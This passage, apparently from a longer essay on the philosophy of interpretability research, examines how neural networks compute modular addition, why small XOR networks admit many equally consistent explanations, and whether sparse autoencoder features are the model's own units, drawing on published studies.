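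But multiplication becomes addition if we write numbers as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* ordered the numbers by exponent before looking for waves, and found only a few frequencies. It showed that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a dial, a structure that the waves used for addition had hidden.

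Networks with other designs also put the numbers on a circle when they learn modular addition. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies that found it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

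### How neurons multiply

The identities in step 2 contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but neurons add their inputs instead of multiplying them. Attention heads can multiply, and two of the four heads in the original network computed some of these products. For the neurons, Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair of inputs and showed that the right products came out, but this check didn't explain how the neurons compute them.

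One of the researchers later guessed that the layer uses a difference of squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A few ReLU neurons can approximate a square by joining straight lines into a curve, so a layer that only adds could multiply this way.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different mechanism in similar networks, which added modulo 59 and had simplified attention that gave both inputs equal weight. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from a factor that all neurons of one frequency share, a neuron takes in a wave shifted by φ, the ReLU cuts off the negative part, and the output weights multiply the result by a wave shifted by 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons, adding up their contributions would amount to computing an integral:

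∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs over the whole circle, and the right-hand side is the score from step 3. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by only 3 to 5 per cent. The researchers also derived a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. This limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but a brute-force check can't provide one at all. They then trained 151 networks from different starting points, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, as the account requires.

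The integral replaced the guess about squares, at least for these networks. The revised explanation still uses sines and cosines, and it adds a step that was missing from the original account.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that use the same frequencies may still combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the "clock", because it adds angles, and describes another, the "pizza".

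The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between a and b, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 is 4 on a clock, and 2 and 8 are at opposite ends of the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so a network can get the answer by identifying the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values instead of products, and neurons with a ReLU can easily compute absolute values.

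The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. At frequency k, the pizza algorithm therefore gives the right answer a lower score when a and b are far apart on the dial. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, whereas the clock algorithm always gives the right answer a score of 1.

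Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence on a − b in a network with constant attention but not in one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got only 33 per cent of sums right with one circle but 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

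Yip and colleagues then found that the clock formula fitted the outputs of an intact pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). Most of the neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raised the right answer's score in exactly the cases where the midpoint was near the centre. When the researchers isolated the part of the ReLU that computes absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. Anyone who judged the explanations only by how well they fitted the network's outputs would have chosen the clock, even though it gets the network's inner steps wrong.

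### One algorithm for all of them?

The *universality hypothesis* holds that networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. In 2025 an overlapping group of researchers published two arguments that clocks and pizzas are compatible with this hypothesis, though they had looked like a counterexample.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the ReLU. At that point most neurons receive something close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ vary from neuron to neuron. They proved that the group's activations form a disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm, if φ and ψ are equal in each neuron, and a torus, the surface of a ring, if φ and ψ are independent. Neither condition can produce the circle that a clock would.

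They found the disc in pizza networks and in supposed clock networks, including the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They found the torus in a design that keeps the vectors for a and b separate at first, but they count it as part of the same family because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc.

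Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present their finding as a correction to Nanda and colleagues, who had described the neurons with products of sines and cosines. However, the two groups measured at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations after the ReLU, which can turn a sum of waves into something that contains products. The shared disc also doesn't by itself explain another difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. In their pizza network, small changes to the vectors for a and b had effects on the outputs that were 99 per cent similar, but in their clock network the similarity was only 33 per cent. So "the same algorithm" here means that the activations have the same shape at one stage of the computation.

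The other argument, from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), is more abstract and starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want a sum modulo 15 and know that it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first fact narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second to 4, 9 or 14, so it must be 14. Sets like these, whose members all leave the same remainder, are examples of *cosets*.

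A prime such as 113 has no factors to divide by in this way, but a similar method works. At frequency 14, the numbers 7, 15 and 23 are next to each other on the dial. McCracken and colleagues call a run like this an approximate coset. A neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain run. Runs at different frequencies have few numbers in common, so several together identify the answer. On this view, clocks and pizzas are two ways to carry out one general procedure. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments on networks with trained input vectors or several layers matched this prediction.

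The logarithm is a real prediction that counts in favour of the new terms, but they are general because they are loose. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on the length of the run, and a plain cosine is positive on about half the dial, so almost any neuron that follows a single wave will be active on an approximate coset of some kind. McCracken and colleagues also say they can't explain why trained input vectors cause a network to use so few frequencies.

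### Representations or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Another is the set of all ways to shuffle a few cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) tried to extend the account of Nanda and colleagues to networks trained on such groups.

A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of the dial. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, multiplies them and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the character, is largest when c is the right answer. For rotations it is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the original algorithm is a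 special case of this one.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) trained networks in the same way but found no evidence that their linear layer multiplied these matrices, except in one trivial case where the matrices are just 1 and −1. The neurons responded to cosets instead. In the card example, all the shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. If shuffle a moves the top card to third place and shuffle b moves the third card to fifth, then doing a and then b moves the top card to fifth. A network can narrow down the answer by combining enough such facts, without any matrices.

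Much of the evidence could support both accounts. For the subgroups these networks used, the number of cosets that two members share rises and falls with the character, so a network that uses cosets will produce outputs that look as though it computes characters. Under both accounts, the network should also fail when the important weights are removed, so that test doesn't distinguish them. The coset account did better only when the researchers looked for the matrix multiplication itself.

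*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to unify the accounts. It shows that the observed coset pattern guarantees correct answers only if several other conditions hold, and notes that the coset researchers had not investigated how fully those conditions hold. A description can therefore be correct about each neuron and still leave out part of why the network succeeds.

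McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. They tested only modular addition and relied on the earlier coset work for shuffles, which leaves many groups unexplored. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) still uses representations in its mathematical account of how training produces the features of such networks.

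### Corrections and redescriptions

Researchers studying modular addition have changed their minds about how the neurons combine the waves and what to call the whole procedure, but through all these revisions they still find numbers arranged on circles and a few key frequencies on which the answers depend. We would expect this if the frequencies were real divisions in the network. It also fits Slater's account of kinds, because a key frequency has several properties that predict one another: periodic weights, groups of neurons that share the frequency, and failure when someone removes it.

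Some of the revisions corrected factual claims, such as whether the matrix multiplication takes place in the shuffle networks and whether the activations of the supposed clock networks form a disc or a circle. Groups with different purposes should still agree on these points.

Whether clocks and pizzas are one algorithm is a different sort of question, because the answer depends on how much detail we include in an algorithm. Someone who wants to know which sums a simplified network will get wrong needs the pizza account, which picks out numbers on opposite sides of the dial. Someone who wants to know how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus can ignore that detail and use approximate cosets. Williams and colleagues would expect this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that both accounts leave out parts of a single full explanation. The history of these networks doesn't decide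 between them. (Smaller networks, with several complete explanations that all fit, are a harder test for the idea of a single one.)

Researchers may also have built some of the Fourier structure into their theories. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that a neuron ends up with a single frequency because the frequencies compete during training, and their initial strength and alignment affect which one wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis splits the weights into Fourier waves at the outset, and so assumes that these are the right terms. The second paper tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

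*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. Learning modular addition therefore doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single frequency, so researchers have to check this in each network. The result doesn't mean that the networks in the other studies, which are far wider, lack Fourier structure.

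## A tiny logic network with many correct explanations

Researchers studying modular addition could compare only the explanations someone had thought of. In a much smaller network, a computer can try every explanation of a given form. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test whether researchers' existing standards single out one explanation.

They call this property *identifiability*, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if enough data would fit only one setting of its parameters. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues expect people with different purposes to explain a network differently, so Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose the same. Every candidate explanation had to explain the same behaviour of the same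 network as a combination of logic gates. Two candidates were incompatible if they named different gates or put the same gates in different places.

### Two ways to search

The behaviour was "exclusive or" (XOR). The network received two inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to output 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned the task perfectly. A single layer can't compute XOR, so the network had to combine simpler gates such as AND, OR and NOT. An explanation must specify which gates the network combines and which neurons compute them.

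Some researchers first find a circuit that does the job by itself and then work out what its neurons mean. Méloux and colleagues imitated this approach by removing neurons and connections in every possible combination and keeping each circuit that still computed XOR. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for cut-offs that would turn every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. They accepted an interpretation if it was *consistent*, meaning that translating a layer into 0s and 1s and then applying the gates gave the same result as letting the network compute the next layer and translating that.

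Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for the neurons that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues imitated this by taking a formula for XOR and trying to match its steps to every possible group of neurons. Besides consistency, they required that changing a step in the formula have the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

Both searches found far too many explanations. In the first network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The other search tried only two formulas, and both fitted. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The search found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network.

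The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 for the circuit-first search and 8 for the algorithm-first search. With five neurons in each layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no significant further drop beyond four gates.

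Nobody can search a language model this way. The largest network that Méloux and colleagues tried distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and they could search only its last few layers. They found 3,209 circuits there that did the same job as those layers. This is some evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, although it concerns only circuits, not their meanings.

### Two readings of the same four neurons

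Méloux and colleagues also list all 24 consistent readings of one circuit from another XOR network. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer, numbered here as 1 and 2 in the first layer and 3 and 4 in the second. In two of the readings, neuron 1 is on unless both inputs are 1, and neuron 2 is on only if both inputs are 0.

They disagree about the rest. In what we can call the *match* reading, neuron 3 detects that the inputs match, and the output is the opposite of neuron 3. In the *differ* reading, neuron 4 detects that the inputs differ, and the output copies neuron 4. Both readings are possible because each neuron in the second layer has three levels of activation, and a reading in 0s and 1s has to merge two of them:

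| Inputs | Activation of neuron 3 | Match reading | Differ reading | Activation of neuron 4 | Match reading | Differ reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 1 | 0 | 0.777 to 0.987 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | below 0.151 | 0 | 0 | above 0.987 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | above 0.397 | 1 | 1 | below 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off for neuron 3 is 0.151 under the match reading and 0.397 under the differ reading. Both are consistent with everything the network does when it runs normally.

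The 24 readings disagree less than the full list suggests, because they use only six combinations of cut-offs. The remaining differences concern cases that never arise. For example, in one reading neuron 3 reverses neuron 1, and in another it is on only if neurons 1 and 2 are both off. These descriptions differ only when neuron 1 is off and neuron 2 is on, which would require both inputs to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

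But the conflict between the match and differ readings is real, because the answer comes from a different neuron in each. Someone who wanted to disable the XOR step would need to know which reading is right.

### Causal abstraction

We can test such claims by intervening. Under *causal abstraction*, an algorithm correctly describes a network at a high level if we can pair its variables with parts of the network so that intervening on a variable has an effect that matches intervening on its paired part. The algorithm must predict both what the network does when left alone and what it would do if someone intervened partway through its computation.

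The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activation of some neuron. Then we run it on a second input, called the base, but replace that neuron's activation with the recorded one. We do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source to check for each variable.

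Suppose we test neuron 3 with a base of 0, 0 and a source of 0, 1. According to the match reading, this turns neuron 3 off, so the output should change to 1. According to the differ reading, the output copies neuron 4, so it should stay at 0. The output can't be both 0 and 1, so at least one reading must fail, although both passed the consistency test.

The algorithm-first search already used interchange interventions, however, and still found 159 perfect placements in the first network. In the network with the 24 readings, the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed. Some of these are the same explanation. "Not both, and at least one" becomes "not (both or neither)" if we swap 0 and 1 in the intermediate steps, and the two formulas occupy the same neurons, so the difference matters no more than a choice of units for mass. But the researchers could also place "at least one"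 in either of two neurons and get a perfect score both times, and those two explanations differ about where the step takes place.

### Mappings of unlimited complexity

Méloux and colleagues paired each step with particular neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated pairings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping between algorithm and network may be arbitrarily complex, we can match almost any algorithm to any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this holds even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

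A lookup table gives some idea of how this can happen. Suppose that a layer of an XOR network has a different activation vector for each of the four inputs. We pick any formula for XOR and write next to each vector the values that the formula's steps would have for that input. An intervention may produce a combination of values that no input produces, so for each such combination we add an unused vector that makes the later layers give the output we need. Every interchange intervention will then succeed, whichever formula we picked, as long as the layer has enough of these vectors.

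A variable defined by such a table is a lot like "grue". It groups cases that may have nothing in common apart from the definition, and it passes every test on the cases we have examined. But we can't work out its value for a new input from the entries already in the table.

Sider's answer to "T-friendly" helps here too. If we count the mapping as part of the explanation, a table with an entry for every input makes the explanation very long, while a single direction or cut-off adds little. But we still have to decide how complex a mapping to allow. Allowing only linear mappings assumes that the network represents the algorithm's variables along directions, so we will miss any that it represents in another way. If we allow more complex mappings, the mapping itself may perform the computation that we attribute to the network. The non-linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT raised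 the same worry on a smaller scale.

Restricting the mapping also isn't enough by itself. The 24 readings used nothing more complicated than one cut-off per neuron.

### The realist reply

Méloux and colleagues are unsure whether any of this is a problem. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations.

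This won't satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that each network has a single ur-explanation, and they have a good reply about the match and differ readings. Neither reading has full explanatory faithfulness, because both give neuron 3 two values when it has three levels. A better account would be that neurons 1 and 2 become less active as the number of 1s in the input rises, and that neuron 3 is least active when there is exactly one 1. Each reading is a cruder version of this account. On this view, there were several readings because the researchers insisted on describing the network in 0s and 1s, although it was not limited to those values.

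The reply doesn't show that there is only one ur-explanation. For this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to the appendix with their "no miracles" argument, where they state that ur-explanations are unique but give no separate argument for it. Even if a network's success would be a miracle without real structure inside it, that structure could still have several good descriptions.

There is only one complete record of the steps a network takes on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it always exists and proves what the output will be. But they don't think it is usually a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Any shorter account has to leave something out, and there may be several equally good ways to shorten it. They come close to conceding that when they endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that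 we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision.

Simplicity might still decide between these explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count it among the most important virtues for choosing an explanation. However, they describe three measures of it that may rank explanations differently: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

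If we count gates and leave out the neuron that each reading doesn't need, the match reading has four gates and the differ reading has three gates and a copy, so the differ reading is simpler only if a copy doesn't count as a gate. That seems a poor reason to believe that the answer comes from neuron 4, especially when we could intervene on neuron 3 to check.

Another virtue on their list is being hard to vary. They call an explanation hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score, where the score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. Such an explanation is a local maximum of the score. There can be many local maxima, so two very different explanations could both be hard to vary.

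### Evidence that singles out one explanation

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability methods also produce explanations too easily. It takes a pragmatic view of explanation but doesn't claim that realists are wrong. It argues that a realist who wants to recover the network's true algorithm must first show that the algorithm is identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles it out.

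This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and a small example in the paper shows why simplicity can't replace the evidence.

The example network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, U and V, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0 and check whether the output still equals the input. The circuits with only U, only V, and both nodes all pass. If we prefer smaller circuits, we discard the one with both nodes. But U and V play the same role in the network, so no preference that treats them equally can decide between the remaining two circuits.

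Now suppose the input is 0 and we force U to be 1. The network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only V predicts 0. Forcing V to be 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only U in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes is consistent with both results, and we would have discarded it if we had preferred simpler explanations.

Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example, though, we knew which interventions would separate the candidates. In a large network, a backup component may take over on some inputs and not on others, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that, until researchers find those interventions, they report every surviving explanation instead of picking one. For U and V, we would have reported before the extra tests that either pathway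 is enough.

### What stricter tests would rule out

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also think that evidence usually picks out a class of explanations rather than a single one. The size of the class depends on what we can do to the system. In their example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet shows the difference. They warn against claiming more than a test supports. If switching off a circuit changes a network's behaviour on certain prompts, this shows that the circuit affects the behaviour on those prompts, but not that it is the only source of the behaviour.

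An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. If researchers briefly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song gets worse immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other circuits. Language models can also compensate when researchers remove some of their attention heads. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state exactly what operation a component performs, and to work out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. The test of neuron 3 has this form, because the match and differ readings predict different outputs.

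A different kind of test would catch explanations that fit only because the mapping is powerful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies with random weights. A lookup table that finds an algorithm in any network would also fail this test. The test doesn't help us choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than the random ones.

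Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. We can apply this to the 24 readings. In each, one first-layer neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, and the other is on only if both are 0. The readings differ on which neuron is which, but they all imply that the first layer distinguishes inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. A researcher can accept this much without choosing a reading, and a realist looking for the network's own divisions could reasonably start there.

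## Sparse autoencoder features in language models

The logic networks were small enough for a computer to try every explanation of a given form. In a language model, researchers can't list the candidate explanations, because nobody knows which components they should mention. For several years, the most popular way to look for these components has been to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the language model's activations. Many hoped that it would find the parts the model itself uses. We can test this by training a slightly different autoencoder, which should find the same parts if they are the model's own.

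### Why single neurons were not enough

Neurons are the obvious candidates for natural components, and the joint-carving test picked them out in the two-neuron network. But neurons in language models are often hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) reports one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this *polysemantic*.

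Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to our vocabulary. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron also form a concept. It looks like a mixture to us because we have no word for it. The model may use this combination, but the mixture could also be a side effect of how the model saves space.

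According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Each property gets a direction, and because there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, they overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks in which this happened. In one arrangement, two dimensions hold five properties, whose directions are 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only property 1 is present, the activation vector points along direction 1. Here is what we get when we measure that vector along all five directions, and what we get when properties 1 and 3 are both present:

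| Present | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Properties 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network can remove the overlap in the first row by subtracting 0.31 from each number and applying a ReLU, which leaves only property 1. But in the second row the same steps leave only property 2, even though property 2 isn't present.

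So superposition works well only if few properties are present at a time. Language plausibly meets this condition, since any one sentence mentions very few of the things that sentences can mention. Language models also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a handful of active properties interfere with one another much less than in this example. If the hypothesis is right, a neuron is polysemantic because many of these directions have a component along its axis.

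### What the autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, usually with many more entries than the activations have dimensions. Given an activation vector x, it first computes a strength for every entry and then rebuilds the vector by adding up the active entries:

s = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following sum as small as possible:

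‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ and grows with the total strength of the active entries. The directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A popular newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest entries for each input.

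Each term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss relies on an assumption about the language model. The reconstruction error relies on the assumption that the model's parts combine by addition. It also weights every pattern in the activations by its size, so a large pattern that no later layer uses can count far more than a small one that the output depends on. This is one reason Apollo Research worries about finding features of the activations instead of features of the model. The sparsity penalty relies on the assumption that, among accurate descriptions of an activation vector, the one whose features have the least total strength is closest to the model's own.

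### The hope for a complete list

Bricken and colleagues (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary of features might identify the model's "true features". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model started to claim that it was the bridge.

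This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the entry is one of the model's basic parts. The dictionary was also clearly incomplete, since the model could name every London borough but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of them.

Some research plans need such a list. By going through all of a model's features, researchers might be able to check that none stands for, say, an intention to deceive. This plan relies on the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that all of a network's computation consists of manipulating features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can grasp. The Golden Gate Bridge entry supports only a weaker claim, that some properties have directions. Even if every variable in a network had a direction, some might have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that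 repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that a list of basic parts would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down any further. They argue that sparse autoencoder dictionaries fail on at least the last two conditions.

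### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one entry often becomes several, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three entries, for letters, digits and encoded text. Feature splitting alone need not be a problem for a realist, because a larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions.

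The sparsity penalty causes a more serious problem. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a blue square then needs two of them. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, the penalty applies to a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. So if the dictionary has room, training will tend to replace the six entries with nine combinations, although the network uses only colours and shapes.

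The same arithmetic can keep a general entry off for some words it should cover. On the word "lion", an entry for words that start with L and an entry for the word itself should both be active. But the total strength is lower if the "lion" entry also takes over the direction for L and the general entry stays off. The label "starts with L" then fits the general entry on most words but fails on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this *feature absorption*. It also tests for splitting by checking whether a probe's accuracy jumps when it can use two entries instead of one. In a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, the wider and sparser ones absorbed more. So adding entries or having fewer active at once won't reliably bring a dictionary closer to the network.

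### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. To compare two dictionaries, they added an entry from the larger to the smaller. If the reconstruction improved, the entry carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the addition counted it twice, so they swapped the overlapping entries instead. They call this method *stitching*.

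Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768 entries. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary had missed something that the larger one captured, so its entries weren't just coarser versions of the larger one's.

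Many of the other entries in the larger dictionaries resembled entries in the smaller ones, and some resembled several at once, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break entries down, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. An entry for Albert Einstein became a combination that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given such a list of components and five possible entries, a language model picked the right entry 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

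The Einstein example shows that we can't call an entry basic just because it appears in an autoencoder's dictionary, but I don't think it proves that the model builds its direction for Einstein from simpler ones. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the recipes leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one direction from another. And a direction for Einstein might be close to a direction for scientists simply because later layers should treat the two in similar ways.

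Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic parts exist. They recommend trying several sizes of dictionary and keeping the one that works best for the task, as pluralists such as Williams and colleagues would suggest. But Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries.

### Starting again from another random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights, which are set by a random seed. If the network has one correct dictionary and training finds it, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

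The entries come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair them in the way that maximizes their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They matched the entries twice, once by the directions that detect them and once by the directions that rebuild them. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

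On average, the unmatched entries were harder to describe than the shared ones, but some could still be described well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

How much dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree depends a lot on the autoencoder. Smaller dictionaries and those trained for longer agreed more. Dictionaries with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of entries were shared. Paulo and Belrose point out that training can settle in many different local optima. This is a property of the autoencoder's objective, and it could be true even if the language model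 had a single correct dictionary. Still, researchers who report the entries from one training run as the model's features would have reported quite a different list with another seed.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The tests with random copies of BERT showed that probes can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

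To score an entry, they had a language model describe the texts that activate it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that had activated the entry. In the larger models, trained and random networks had very similar scores. Only a control that replaced each word with fresh noise at every occurrence scored no better than guessing.

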